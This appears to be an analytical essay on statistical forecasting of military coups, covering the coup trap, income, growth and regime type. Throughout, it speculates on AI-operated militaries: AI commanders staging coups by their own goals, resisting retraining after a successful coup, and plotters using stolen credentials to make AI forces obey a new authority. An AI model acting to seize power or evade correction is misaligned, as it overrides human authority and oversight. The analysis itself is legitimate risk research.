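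Their live forecast for April to September 2014 put Ukraine first at 28 per cent, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19 and Yemen at 10. The probabilities for the top twenty countries add up to about 1.2, so even if every number was right, nearly all of those countries should have had no such event. Thailand was fifth, at 6 per cent. Its constitutional court removed the prime minister in early May, and the army seized power two weeks later. Beger and Ward's forecasts for 2017, which were for coup attempts specifically, gave Burundi the highest risk at 12 per cent, according to Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* Likewise, ten countries with a 10 per cent risk each should produce about one attempt between them.

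The best-known continuous system was CoupCast, which published monthly estimates of coup risk for the organisation One Earth Future. It had only about 600 coups to learn from, according to *Predicting Regime Change*, an article about the system. The public estimates in the original data files stop in August 2021, in the middle of the wave of coups in Africa. The project moved to the University of Central Florida that December, and Jonathan Powell, who now directs it, planned a relaunch for spring 2025.

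Cebotari and colleagues trained their model on 55 predictors using data from 1970 to 2019 and tested it on data from 2020 to 2022. The AUC was 0.88. Of the ten countries that had coups, all but Myanmar were among the 25 with the highest predicted risk. Counted by country over the three years, recall was 90 per cent and precision was 36 per cent.

This result is good, but it was easier to achieve than it looks. The ranking averages three yearly predictions, each using data up to the year before. A recent coup raises a country's predicted risk, so Mali's 2020 coup would have helped raise its position in the ranking, where Mali then counts as a successful prediction. Cebotari and colleagues also acknowledge that the model picks up lasting differences between countries more than passing pressures. It is therefore better at predicting where coups will happen than when. Outsiders can't examine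 the false alarms because the study withholds the names of high-risk countries that had no coup, on grounds of political sensitivity.

Human forecasters have the same trouble with timing. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* asked 95 people about the next six months, and their final combined forecast was 28 per cent. Madagascar then had a coup in October 2025. One outcome can't show that the forecast was wrong, but 28 per cent looks low given that Africa had nine successful coups between January 2020 and September 2025. If coups occurred at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in any six months would be about 54 per cent. The forecasters may have been swayed by the two years without a successful coup after Gabon's in August 2023.

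### From prediction to cause

A forecaster can use a variable without knowing why it predicts coups, but anyone who wants to prevent coups needs to know why. So does anyone asking whether the variable would still predict them if machines replaced the officers.

Slow growth is a robust predictor of coups and a plausible cause, but coups also slow growth. In *Political Fragility*, another IMF study, Tucker and Aya (2026) estimate that a coup cuts growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year. Gassebner and colleagues guard against this problem by using the previous year's growth and controlling for the time since the last coup. They describe no such lag for purges or government crises, which they took from annual data. If a ruler survived a coup attempt in March and purged the army in April, the purge would be counted as already present in March. Rulers may also purge officers because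 they have heard of a plot, in which case the plot leads to both the purge and the coup attempt.

The LSE student project on coup risk found that countries whose courts place stronger limits on the executive have a higher predicted risk. Forecasters could use this result, but it doesn't show that the courts cause the risk, so it doesn't justify weakening them to prevent a coup.

Coups in neighbouring countries score only 0.71 in the extreme bounds analysis, and an earlier analysis of the same kind, by Miller, Joseph and Ohl, also found that coups don't spread from country to country. Yet neighbouring coups are among the main reasons the IMF model predicts a high risk for Niger. A coup in a neighbouring country may help to identify a dangerous region without making another coup more likely.

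Cebotari and colleagues say that their methods don't establish causes, but they also conclude that better policies and continued donor support would reduce the risk of coups in fragile states, which is a causal claim. The same team is more careful in *State Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025), where they identify fragile states by how strongly the states react to shocks and treat the reasons for that reaction as a separate question.

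## The coup trap: why past coups predict future ones

Coups are concentrated in a few countries and often follow each other closely. Gassebner and colleagues found that 14 per cent of coups happened in a year when the same country had already had one. Researchers call this pattern the coup trap, a name that implies each coup helps to cause the next. Coups would also cluster if some countries had been more prone to them all along.

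### The evidence for a trap

One coup could lead to another through poverty if coups make a country poorer and poor countries have more coups. Londregan and Poole (1990) tested this in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* with data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They estimated the chance of a coup and the rate of economic growth jointly, so that each could affect the other. A coup made further coups more likely, but they found little evidence that coups slow growth. Something besides lost growth therefore linked coups in their data. Tucker and Aya's more recent finding that coups do slow growth suggests that poverty may explain part of the trap.

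The effect seems to fade with time. In Gassebner and colleagues' summary of the 1990 paper, a recent coup significantly predicts another, but a country's longer record of coups does not consistently do so. Collier and Hoeffler (2005) measured this in Africa in *Coup Traps*, counting 336 successful coups, failed attempts and reported plots. An average African country had a 10.4 per cent chance of a new plot in any year. Doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk by 62.7 per cent, while doubling income per head cut it by 14.3 per cent. Of their five predictors, only the time since the last plot stayed significant when Collier and Hoeffler tried other statistical models.

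Both studies have problems with their data. Collier and Hoeffler include reported plots, and a ruler who has just survived one may look harder for others, or invent them. Londregan and Poole took their coups from a handbook that, as Powell and Thyne point out, also counts transfers of power by rebels and other groups outside the government. But the link between past and future coups doesn't depend on that handbook. Gassebner and colleagues list twelve studies that used a measure of past coups, and in nine of them it significantly predicted more coups.

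### Lasting differences between countries

Statisticians call it state dependence when one event itself changes the chance of the next. Even without state dependence, lasting differences between countries can make those with a past coup more likely to have another. Suppose that 100 countries each have a 20 per cent chance of a coup every year, that another 100 have a 1 per cent chance, and that a coup changes neither figure. The average risk is 10.5 per cent. In a typical year 21 countries have a coup, and 20 of them are in the high-risk group. Those 21 countries therefore have an average risk of about 19 per cent the following year. A researcher who couldn't see the two groups might conclude that a coup nearly doubles the risk of another.

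The risk would also appear to fade. In each year after a coup, a fifth of the remaining high-risk countries have another one, while almost all the low-risk countries stay quiet. After *n* quiet years, the average risk among the countries that have had no new coup is

$$\frac{0.2\times(0.2\times0.8^n)+0.01\times(0.01\times0.99^n)}{0.2\times0.8^n+0.01\times0.99^n}$$

| Quiet years since the last coup | Share of countries from the high-risk group | Average risk in the next year |
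|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19% |
| 10 | 70% | 14% |
| 20 | 22% | 5% |
| 30 | 3% | 2% |

No country in this example becomes safer, yet the average risk falls by 64 per cent between the tenth and twentieth year without a coup. Collier and Hoeffler reported almost the same fall for a doubling of the time without a coup. Their main regression controlled for income, growth, ethnic composition and the time since independence, but it didn't give each country its own baseline risk. Lasting differences between countries could therefore explain much of their result. Londregan and Poole used region fixed effects, which don't solve this problem because countries in the same region, such as Costa Rica and Bolivia, can have different baseline risks.

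In the extreme bounds analysis by Gassebner and colleagues, a previous coup is no longer a robust predictor once country fixed effects control for stable differences between countries. The average estimate falls slightly below zero. The estimates are still statistically significant in 73 per cent of those regressions, but their sign varies so much that some of the significant ones must be positive and others negative.

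This result doesn't rule out a trap, because the previous-coup indicator is a poor test within a single country. The indicator stays at 0 through the month of the first coup. If a country had its first coup two years after independence and then one every ten years, its coup rate would be five times higher before the indicator changed than afterwards, so the first coup would seem to have made the country safer.

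The time since the last coup is a better test, because it resets after every coup. With country fixed effects, none of its three terms counts as robust on its own, but together they remain significant in most regressions. Their median p-value is about 3 in a million, which is the probability of a pattern at least this strong if timing made no difference. The mean p-value is much higher, at 0.089, so some combinations of variables give far weaker results.

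Risk can also change within a country for reasons unrelated to past coups. If a civil war raised a safe country's yearly risk to 20 per cent for a decade, coups would cluster in that decade, and a country fixed effect would not absorb the change. Gassebner and colleagues report that Belkin and Schofer found a strong effect for structural vulnerability but no significant effect for a recent coup, which suggests that such conditions matter. However, a measure of vulnerability may itself reflect the damage a coup has done.

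The 14 per cent of coups that followed another in the same year are harder to explain by constant differences between countries alone. If every coup happened in a country with a steady 20 per cent yearly risk, and coups were independent, only about 10 per cent would follow another in the same calendar year. Either some countries had much higher risks than that, at least for a time, or one coup made another more likely over the next few months. The evidence as a whole fits the view that a coup raises the risk of another for a fairly short time, and that countries' risks already differed greatly before their first coup.

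### How countries escape

Countries can also leave the trap. In *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, Lehoucq (2026) used data on more than 320 military coups in 18 countries between 1900 and 2014. Slightly fewer than half of the coups removed the president. He argues that the formal and informal rules of political competition determine whether a country falls into the trap. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attacks on their authority and negotiated a return to elections. Rulers in Mexico and Nicaragua instead purged rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled civilian opponents, and built lasting dictatorships.

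In earlier work with the political scientist Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, Lehoucq had found that a recent coup raises the risk of another, but that open political competition removes this effect. In countries without such competition, the risk was high just after a coup and fell with time. In competitive systems, it was lower on average and didn't depend on the time since the last coup. This pattern fits a coup trap that political competition can end. But the falling risk could also come from the sorting in the two-group example, if the uncompetitive countries differed in their underlying risk. Gassebner and colleagues also record the effect of competition in that study as not consistently significant.

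Lehoucq's statistical model correctly predicts 80 per cent of the successful coups, though that figure doesn't count false alarms. He uses the false alarms, presidents who survived despite a high predicted risk, to explain how the trap works. In these cases he found an "atmosphere of crisis", in which people widely expected the president to fall. Plotters took advantage of such expectations. An officer who thinks the president will fall anyway has less reason to stay loyal, and past coups make that belief more credible.

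### Whether coups spread between countries

If a coup makes another more likely in the same country, it might also do so in neighbouring countries. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of "coup contagion" during the recent wave of coups in Africa. World Politics Review's *Don't Blame Contagion for the Resurgence in Coups* objected that several coups in the Sahel are not clear evidence that one led to another. Neighbouring countries may share the same weaknesses, or the same shock may hit them all. *Are Coups Really Contagious* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) argued that the methods behind earlier findings of contagion could not distinguish these explanations from actual contagion.

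Those earlier findings also conflict, as Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious* shows. In 1975, Richard Li and William Thompson found contagion in a worldwide sample, and James Lutz and Tormod Lunde later found it in Africa. But Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán found that a coup in one Latin American country made coups in neighbouring countries less likely. Miller and colleagues found no relationship worldwide, whichever links between countries they assumed to matter.

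By contrast, their analysis suggests that transitions to democracy, strikes and protests do spread. They argue that whatever spreads mass movements is unlikely to spread violence led by elites. One plausible reason is that protesters can learn from a successful uprising abroad that crowds can win, whereas an officer still doesn't know after a foreign coup whether his own colleagues would join him.

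### Why one coup might lead to another

Experience is the mechanism that depends most directly on people. Officers who have taken part in a coup know how to organise one and which colleagues they can trust. In an automated force commanded by officers, fewer people would hold this knowledge. They would also need fewer accomplices, so one successful conspiracy might leave behind most of the knowledge and trusted colleagues needed for the next.

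In an obedient AI force, plotters would need to know how to make the systems accept a new authority, for instance with stolen credentials. Engineers could block that method in every unit at once, whereas no government can erase what its officers remember. But until the engineers blocked it, anyone who learned the method could use it, including people who had no part in the first coup. If several countries bought their systems from the same supplier, the method might also work abroad, and coups could then spread between countries more easily than they seem to now.

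A self-directed AI force might retain the experience of a coup far longer than an officer corps does, because all copies of a commander that took part could have what it learned. Human officers retire, which may be one reason the risk of another coup fades. Retraining the AI commanders or restoring an earlier version might erase the experience, but not necessarily the disposition to stage a coup, since the earlier version was the one that decided to act. After a successful coup, a government that wanted to retrain the commanders might no longer control them.

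A coup also breaks the norm that soldiers never overthrow governments, because officers who believed it now know that their own soldiers have done so. This would still matter in an automated force commanded by officers. An obedient AI force might have no such belief, but it would need a rule for recognising authority, and a successful coup would mean that someone had bypassed or rewritten that rule. If the new rule were to obey whoever controls the presidential palace, the next coup would be easier. A self-directed AI force could learn of the coup from public records even if retraining had removed its own memory of it. It is unknown whether one more precedent would affect systems that had already learned about hundreds of coups.

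A coup can reveal that a government is weak because few units will defend it, the public will stay at home, or foreign governments will accept the result. This information raises the risk of another coup mainly by revealing an opportunity, so the effect should carry over to any force able to reach the capital. In an officer-commanded automated force, the human officers would learn from the earlier coup. In an obedient AI force, it would be the people who could give or forge orders, and in a self-directed AI force, the AI commanders. Some of the information would be out of date if machines replaced the units that had stood aside, but the behaviour of the public and of foreign governments would still be informative.

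Collier and Hoeffler, who emphasise legitimacy, argue that an army's loyalty is normally the main barrier to a coup. A ruler who takes power by force weakens that loyalty, they argue, because he can't defend his own coup without justifying the next one. They treat the existence of coup traps as a test of this theory, but shared experience or lasting differences between countries would produce the same pattern.

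Comparing failed with successful coups is more informative, because only a successful coup installs a ruler who lacks legitimacy. The evidence is mixed. According to Gassebner and colleagues, Miller, Joseph and Ohl link a recent coup of any kind to more coups but find no stable effect for recent successful ones. Lunde, studying Africa, finds that past successful coups raise the risk.

The legitimacy mechanism would apply to an officer-commanded automated force, whose officers could ask why they should obey a man who had disobeyed his own superiors. It might disappear in an obedient AI force. Once the systems recognised the new ruler, they would carry out his orders however he had come to power. One coup could then end the trap, much as the purges in Mexico and Nicaragua did, because hardly anyone could remove the new ruler. In a self-directed AI force, legitimacy would matter only if the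 AI commanders' own goals gave it some weight.

If a country had recently automated its army, a coup by human officers five years earlier would still be evidence of weak institutions, which might leave the government exposed to whoever controlled the new force. But it would provide little evidence about how AI commanders would behave. A forecaster who used the old coefficient on the time since the last coup would be assuming that automation had changed neither the risk from weak institutions nor the risk from commanders.

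## National income and economic growth

Wealth may partly explain why some countries were more prone to coups than others before their first one. Researchers measure it as income per head, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population. Economic growth is the yearly change in that figure. A poor country can grow quickly and a rich one can fall into recession, so income and growth could affect coups differently.

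### Poor countries and shrinking economies

Londregan and Poole described poverty as the common denominator of all coups. The Globalist's *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (2005), adapted from a book by the economist Benjamin Friedman, cites an unnamed "classic study", apparently theirs, which found that each doubling of income per head cut the chance of a successful coup by 40 to 70 per cent, depending on the region. At those rates, a country ten times as rich as another would be between about 5 and 55 times less likely to have a successful coup.

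Later estimates are much smaller. Collier and Hoeffler's 2005 figure for Africa, a 14 per cent fall in risk per doubling, would make the richer country only about 40 per cent safer. In the extreme bounds analysis by Gassebner and colleagues, income isn't a robust predictor. With region fixed effects, their average estimate implies that doubling income lowers the monthly chance of a coup by about 0.01 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 0.08 points to a rise of 0.05, and even the largest fall is well short of a 40 per cent cut. With country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time, the interval runs from a fall of 0.35 points to a rise of 0.11. That range includes an effect as large as the older study's lower figure, so it remains unclear whether getting richer makes a country much safer.

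The Globalist's two examples, Thailand and Ghana, show how far a single country can depart from the average. They had almost the same income per head around 1980, and by 2005 Thailand's was $7,500 and Ghana's $2,200. Yet Thailand's army seized power in 2006 and 2014, while Ghana has had no successful coup since 1981.

The evidence on growth is more consistent. Friedman's account also covers a study of 121 coups and similar irregular changes of government from the 1960s to the early 1980s. It compares the average growth of income per head in three kinds of year:

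| | Coup or similar change | Major legal change of government | No major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | −1.4% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Africa | −2.6% | −0.8% | 1.9% |
| Asia | 1.0% | 1.4% | 3.5% |

These averages can't show whether the downturn or the coup came first. Galetovic and Sanhueza's *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* (2000) estimates that a recession raises the probability of a coup attempt in the following year by 47 per cent, for example from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent. It finds only a weak effect for the level of income. In its model, people can't observe an autocrat's policies directly, so they judge him by how the economy is doing.

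Other researchers have found no effect of growth, and Krishnarajan, in *Economic growth and coup attempts*, lists published studies on both sides.

### Using the weather to isolate a shock

*Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Kim, 2016) suggested two reasons why the studies disagree. The first is that growth figures for poor countries are unreliable. Kim compared four widely used datasets and found only moderate correlations between their growth rates (0.49 to 0.78). The second is that temporary and lasting shocks may have different effects. A lasting shock weakens the government but also reduces what a new ruler would gain. A temporary shock, such as one bad harvest, weakens the government without reducing that gain, so it should make a coup more attractive.

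To isolate temporary shocks, Kim used rainfall and temperature as instrumental variables. An instrument is something that changes the suspected cause, here growth, and has no other connection with the outcome. Low rainfall and high temperatures reduce growth in many countries, and no conspiracy can cause a drought. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, had already used rainfall this way in 41 African countries, where a five-point drop in growth raised the likelihood of civil conflict by half. In its simplest form, the calculation is

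$$\text{effect of growth on coups} = \frac{\text{change in coup risk after bad weather}}{\text{change in growth after bad weather}}$$

If bad weather lowered growth by 2 points and raised coup risk by 1 point, each lost point of growth would account for half a point of the added risk.

Kim found that a drop in growth of 6 to 8 percentage points, or one standard deviation, raised the probability of a coup attempt by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Ordinary regressions gave an increase of only 0.08 to 0.6 percentage points. Kim used oil prices to capture lasting shocks, because oil prices affect national income for years. These shocks had little effect on coups.

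The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Powell and Thyne list coup attempts in fewer than one country-year in twenty, so an extra 10 points would roughly triple the average risk. Unreliable data can explain only part of the gap between the two sets of estimates. If errors in the growth datasets were independent and equally large, a correlation of 0.49 would mean that ordinary regressions underestimate the true effect by about half. Correcting for that would raise the estimate from 0.6 points to about 1.2, still far below 9. The weather estimate also applies mainly to countries where a bad harvest can depress the whole economy, and these may be unusually vulnerable.

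Bad weather might also lead to coups without reducing growth first. Gerling (2017), in *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters*, used rainfall as an instrument for urban protests in 39 sub-Saharan countries and found that such protests make coup attempts more likely. If rainfall affects protests directly, for instance because people stay at home when it rains, Kim's estimate of the effect of growth wrongly includes the effect of those protests. The two studies are compatible if drought reduces incomes and people protest because of the loss. Kim does find that growth affects coup risk partly through protests, which can show hesitant plotters that the public would accept a coup.

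Officers who command automated units could still use protests as a public signal to coordinate a coup, though they would have fewer colleagues to coordinate with. AI commanders that could exchange plans directly might not need such a signal, but protests would still help them estimate how much resistance to expect.

### What coups do to income, and what control variables hide

Coups may also be one reason poor countries are poor. *Uncertain Times* (Grier, Grier and Moncrieff, 2025) compared changes in income after successful coups with changes in countries that had none. Five years after a coup, income per head was 10 to 12 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, mainly because investment fell, the rule of law deteriorated and repression increased.

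*Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson 2016) compared successful coups with failed ones, because both happen in countries with similar troubles. In the more democratic countries, a successful coup lowered growth by as much as 1 to 1.3 per cent a year over a decade. In autocracies the estimated effect was small, uncertain and sometimes positive. Incerti and Incerti dispute the wider claim that instability systematically depresses investment. They found that share prices tended to fall by about 2 per cent after coups, a modest drop, though share prices reflect the prospects of listed companies rather than the whole country.

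These losses are too small to explain why some countries are ten times richer than others. A gap that large would take about twenty coups, each permanently reducing income by 11 per cent. Reverse causation is a much bigger problem for growth in the year of the coup. In Friedman's worldwide figures, growth was 4.1 percentage points lower in coup years than in years without coups. If a coup cuts growth by 2.3 points in the same year, as Tucker and Aya estimate, that effect would account for more than half of the gap.

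If higher income allows a country to build reliable courts and those courts deter coups, controlling for institutions can hide part of income's effect, just as controlling for past coups can. The hidden part equals the effect of income on the control variable multiplied by that variable's effect on coups, so it is large only if the control variable is strongly associated with coups. All of Gassebner and colleagues' regressions include democracy, but its average coefficient is close to zero, so leaving it out would hardly change the estimate for income. A previous coup adds 1.3 percentage points to the monthly risk in the regressions with region fixed effects. If doubling a country's income made it 10 percentage points less likely to have a coup in its past, leaving out that variable would raise the estimated reduction in risk from a doubling from about 0.01 to 0.15 percentage points a month.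 But if good courts came first and made a country both rich and safe, the estimate for income would include the courts' effect unless the regression controlled for them.

### Why wealth might protect a government

There are at least six explanations for why rich countries might have fewer coups. They lead to different predictions about the data and about armed forces without human officers.

The first explanation is that an officer in a rich country can leave for a well-paid civilian job, and would lose that prospect by joining a failed coup. If this protects rich governments, the risk of a coup should depend on what people with an officer's skills can earn, rather than on average income. It should also differ between two equally rich countries if employers in only one of them readily hire retired officers. Kim's results fit this explanation badly. Only the weather shocks raised the risk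 of a coup, although one drought barely affects an officer's career and a lasting oil shock might. Career prospects could still help explain why rich countries are safer in the long run.

Officers who command automated units would still have careers to lose. But if machines took over civilian jobs as well, officers might have few civilian jobs to return to, however rich the country was. If AI systems held the command posts, the careers that mattered would be those of the few engineers and officials who could change whom the systems obey, rather than officers' careers.

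Wealth also gives governments more tax revenue, which they can use to keep soldiers content. According to Transcend's *Map*, this is one reason why coups have become rarer as Africa and Latin America have grown richer. Collier and Hoeffler (2006) model extortion in which the military threatens a coup and the government responds by raising military spending. If governments prevent coups by paying soldiers, coup risk should depend more on government revenue than on citizens' incomes. A fall in oil prices is a rough test of this, because oil money often goes straight to the state. Kim found little effect on coup risk, but a lasting fall in revenue also makes the state less worth seizing, which could offset the added risk from unpaid soldiers. A loss of revenue that everyone expected to be brief would be a better test.

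This protection would disappear in a force whose AI commanders had no use for money. A poor government might struggle to buy spare parts, but that would weaken the force without making it less loyal.

A complex economy may also be impossible to run by force. Plotters can occupy a ministry, but they can't compel investors to stay or engineers to do good work, so they would gain less from a coup in a country that depends on manufacturing and services than in an equally rich one that depends on a few guarded oil fields. Trade should also discourage coups, because businesses fear losing foreign customers and investors. The evidence for this is weak. Gassebner and colleagues tested trade, mineral revenue and oil production, and none was a robust predictor. Grier and colleagues found that coups damage the economy, but the plotters in those cases went ahead anyway.

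This explanation applies whether humans or AI systems command the army. An automated force needs electricity, fuel and computer chips, and as long as people supply them, even AI commanders would have to keep those people working. But AI commanders might not care about the rest of the economy, so they could tolerate a collapse that would ruin a human ruler. If AI systems also ran the power stations and factories, whoever controlled those systems could keep production going without anyone else's consent.

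Citizens and civil servants can also deliberately refuse to cooperate. Meyersson notes that when Alberto Natusch seized power in Bolivia in 1979, his coup failed after unexpected resistance, especially from the labour unions. Bolivia was poor, so the strength of its unions mattered more than wealth. If organised refusal is what protects governments, countries with strong unions and independent civil services should be safer than equally rich countries without them. Income should also be a better predictor of whether coups fail than of how often they are attempted, unless plotters foresee the resistance.

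Baker and colleagues found the reverse. Higher income went with fewer attempts, but in most versions of their model it had no clear link with regime strength. However, the usual way of counting coups may hide this kind of failure. Natusch held the presidency for about two weeks, so his coup would count as a success under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule.

Automation would weaken this protection in stages. Automating the military would remove the ordinary soldiers who can refuse to fire on a crowd, even if human officers stayed in command. Strikes by workers and officials would still be effective as long as the state needed their labour. Once machines did most of the work, a general strike might do little harm to a new ruler.

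Income may also have no protective effect of its own and simply be higher in countries with settled institutions. If so, a poor country with strong courts and accepted rules of succession should be safe, while a newly rich country without them should still be at risk. Ghana and Thailand fit this pattern, but two countries are weak evidence. The LSE student project also found that military influence in government was more than six times as important as any other predictor. But that measure partly reflects whether the army is already outside civilian control, which is close to the problem it is meant to predict. Gassebner and colleagues found mixed evidence on institutions. Secure property rights robustly predict fewer coups, but longer-lasting regimes had slightly more coups after controlling for country fixed effects and the time since the last coup.

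Institutions can stop a coup only if armed people recognise their authority. In Spain in 1981, Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero and 200 members of the Civil Guard gave up shortly after King Juan Carlos publicly denounced the plotters. Human officers commanding automated units might do the same. An obedient AI force would stand down only if its designers had given the king, or perhaps a court, the power to override its orders. A self-directed AI force would stand down only if its commanders' own goals gave weight to legal authority. Even a country with excellent courts could therefore lose this protection if its army's software did not follow their rulings.

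The last explanation is that the state is a smaller prize in a country with great private wealth. Ambitious people there can get rich in business, and a ruler can't simply confiscate what others own. Gassebner and colleagues argue that seizing the state is more attractive when property rights are insecure, natural resources are abundant, inequality is high and the state is large. Only property rights passed their test. Secure property also requires reliable courts, so this result could reflect the protection that good institutions provide rather than the smaller prize. A better test would compare countries with equally reliable courts. If the explanation is right, coups should be more common in those where the state controls more of the economy.

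Automation could reverse the effect of national income on how much plotters stand to gain from a coup. If machines produced most of a country's wealth and the state could take control of them, whoever seized the state might get nearly everything the country produced. Officers or officials who wanted wealth would then have a stronger motive in a richer country. Secure property rights would deter them only if someone could still enforce a court's ruling against the force they commanded. An AI commander might have no use for luxury, but it could want electricity and computing power if they served its goals.

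### A kind of rich country that has never existed

A serious objection to using the income findings is that no country in the data combines great wealth with an army and an economy that run largely without people. In the countries researchers have studied, high income usually came with skilled workers whom the state needed and officers who had careers to lose. Automation could remove those conditions while income kept rising. An existing model would probably still produce a low estimate of coup risk from such a country's income, but that estimate would depend on protections that automation may have removed.

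Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because their governments can collect large revenues with little help from most citizens. If wealth raised the risk of coups whenever it didn't depend on people's work, these states should have more coups than their income suggests. Neither oil production nor oil exports was a robust predictor of coups in Gassebner and colleagues' analysis, so the evidence doesn't clearly show such an effect. It offers little reassurance about AI-operated militaries, however, because oil states still have human officers, whom rulers can pay, and need people to staff their ministries and guard their palaces.

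The risk of a coup would depend heavily on whether a country automated its army or its economy first. A country that automated its army first would still need people to repair machines, run ports and collect taxes, so a coup leader would have to win their cooperation or coerce them. Coercion might become easier, because no soldier could refuse to take part. If the economy were automated first, human officers would still have their personal motives, but civilians would already have lost much of their power to resist. Income per head could be the same in both countries, so to compare their risks, a forecaster would need to know how much of the state's revenue still depended on human work and who could countermand an order to the army.

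## Regime type, legitimacy and political crisis

If accepted rules protect a government, democracies should have fewer coups than dictatorships, because voters chose the leaders and the leaders' opponents can hope to win the next election. But autocrats can protect themselves by spying on officers, punishing suspects without trial and surrounding themselves with loyal guards. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, cites evidence that authoritarian regimes keep more of these protective forces than democracies do.

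But harsh punishment doesn't seem to deter plotters. In the extreme bounds analysis by Gassebner and colleagues, a measure of state violence against citizens robustly predicts more coups, with scores of 0.93 and 0.92. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites sometimes choose repression because they expect to lose less from it than from concessions, even though they know it may backfire. Rulers may also become more repressive because they already fear a coup.

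### Why the effect of democracy is disputed

Part of the disagreement comes from when in the year researchers record the regime. A widely used measure counts a country as a democracy if it fills its main offices through contested elections and incumbents leave when they lose. It records the regime as it stands at the end of each year. Meyersson found that coups against elected leaders tend to bring in authoritarian institutions, so a democracy overthrown in June will usually be recorded as an autocracy for that year.

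Suppose democracies and autocracies each have 50 coups in 1,000 country-years, a risk of 5 per cent, and half of the coups succeed. If every successful coup against a democracy leaves an autocracy behind, coding regime type at the end of the year moves 25 of the democracies' coups, and the country-years in which they occurred, into the autocracy group. Democracies then appear to have 25 coups in 975 country-years (2.6 per cent) and autocracies 75 in 1,025 (7.3 per cent), so democracy seems to cut the risk by almost two thirds even though it has no effect.

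Using the previous December's regime avoids this error, but the government may change before the coup. In Fiji, an election replaced the government in April 1987, and coups followed in May and October. A code for December 1986 therefore describes a government that had already left office when the first coup took place. This matters because new governments may be especially vulnerable to coups.

Gassebner and colleagues identified which kind of regime was in power in the month of each coup. With this coding, democracies had on average a monthly coup risk 0.04 percentage points higher than autocracies, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 points lower to 0.28 points higher. Since the average monthly risk is below 1 per cent, the data can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Having democratic neighbours more consistently predicted fewer coups, possibly because those neighbours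 refuse to cooperate with a government that soldiers have installed.

Democracy might also have two effects that cancel out. *Coup d'État and Democracy* (Bell, 2016) argues that legal limits on leaders make it harder for them to repress their rivals. Rivals who feel safer have less reason to strike first, but any plot they attempt is more dangerous. Democracies were about half as likely as civilian-led autocracies to use coup-related repression. They faced about as many coup attempts, but those attempts were nearly twice as likely to succeed.

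The formula for the plotters' decision shows how large the effect on motives would have to be. In the earlier example, success was worth 10 to the officers and failure −8. Raising their chance of success from 35 to 65 per cent adds 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 to the value of an attempt. If officers in the democracy are no more inclined to attempt a coup, the status quo must be worth about 5.4 more to them, or something else must hold them back.

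According to Gassebner and colleagues' summary of Bell's results, democracy as such had no significant effect on coups, but constraints on the executive significantly reduced them. That is hard to reconcile with Bell's conclusion that such constraints don't affect the number of attempts.

If Bell is right, automation could make democracies more vulnerable to coups. AI commanders that didn't fear dismissal or arrest would gain nothing from a leader's restraint, so restraint would no longer protect the leader from them, and the leader would still be slow to act against human conspirators. However, a democracy that needs a warrant to tap its generals' telephones might be free to inspect the software that commands its army.

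### Partly democratic and military governments

A comparison between democracies and autocracies can also hide a higher risk in the regimes between them. If the yearly risk were 3 per cent in dictatorships, 8 per cent in mixed regimes and 3 per cent in democracies, a straight line fitted to the three would be flat. Among the studies that Gassebner and colleagues reviewed, Hiroi and Omori found significantly fewer coups in both full democracies and full autocracies than in the regimes between them, as did Johnson and Thyne. Two other studies found the same pattern, but their estimates aren't statistically significant.

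Mixed regimes may have a higher risk of coups because they have neither a dictator's means of repression nor a democracy's accepted right to rule. Another possible reason is that many of them are in transition. Hiroi and Omori found a higher risk in transitional regimes too, so the risk may come from the transition rather than from the mixture of institutions.

Coups are more common under governments led by military officers. Of the 14 earlier studies in Gassebner and colleagues' review that include military rule or a military leader as a variable, 13 found that it was associated with more coups, and nine of those results were statistically significant. In their own regressions, having an officer as chief executive is associated with a monthly coup risk about 0.17 percentage points higher, but the variable does not meet their threshold for a robust predictor. The regressions control for past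 coups, and many officers come to power through coups, so this estimate may leave out part of the effect.

A military ruler has fellow officers who command their own troops and have much the same claim to power. This would still be true if those officers commanded machines instead. But if an AI force obeyed the ruler directly, a general who became president would have no armed colleagues, so his military background would probably be of little use in predicting a coup.

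### What a crisis does

Government crises are among the strongest predictors of coups, but other kinds of unrest are less consistent. Gassebner and colleagues' results for them are:

| Event | Score, region fixed effects | Score, country fixed effects | Average rise in monthly risk per event (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General strikes | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Riots | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.05–0.06 |
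| Anti-government demonstrations | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Guerrilla warfare | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.09–0.11 |

Like the figures for purges, these come from annual data, so a general strike that unions call to resist a coup can count as already present when the coup took place. A government crisis may also be an early stage of the coup, as when ministers resign because the generals have withdrawn their support. Researchers could check for these problems by counting only crises from earlier months, although a slow conspiracy could still cause a crisis well before the coup.

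Protests can also show plotters that the government is weak. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'état*, assume that an officer will join a coup only if he expects others to join. A large protest reveals what many citizens think of the leader, and every officer knows that his colleagues have seen it too. An officer who privately believes the government is strong may still join because he expects the protest to persuade the others. Casper and Tyson call this overreaction, since the officers give the protest more weight than its information about the leader justifies. Their model predicts that protests help plotters more where the media are free to report them, and their data show a stronger link between protests and coups in those countries.

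People trying to take control of an obedient AI force would have no officers to win over, but they might still watch for public protests, because they would need to know whether the public would accept them as rulers.

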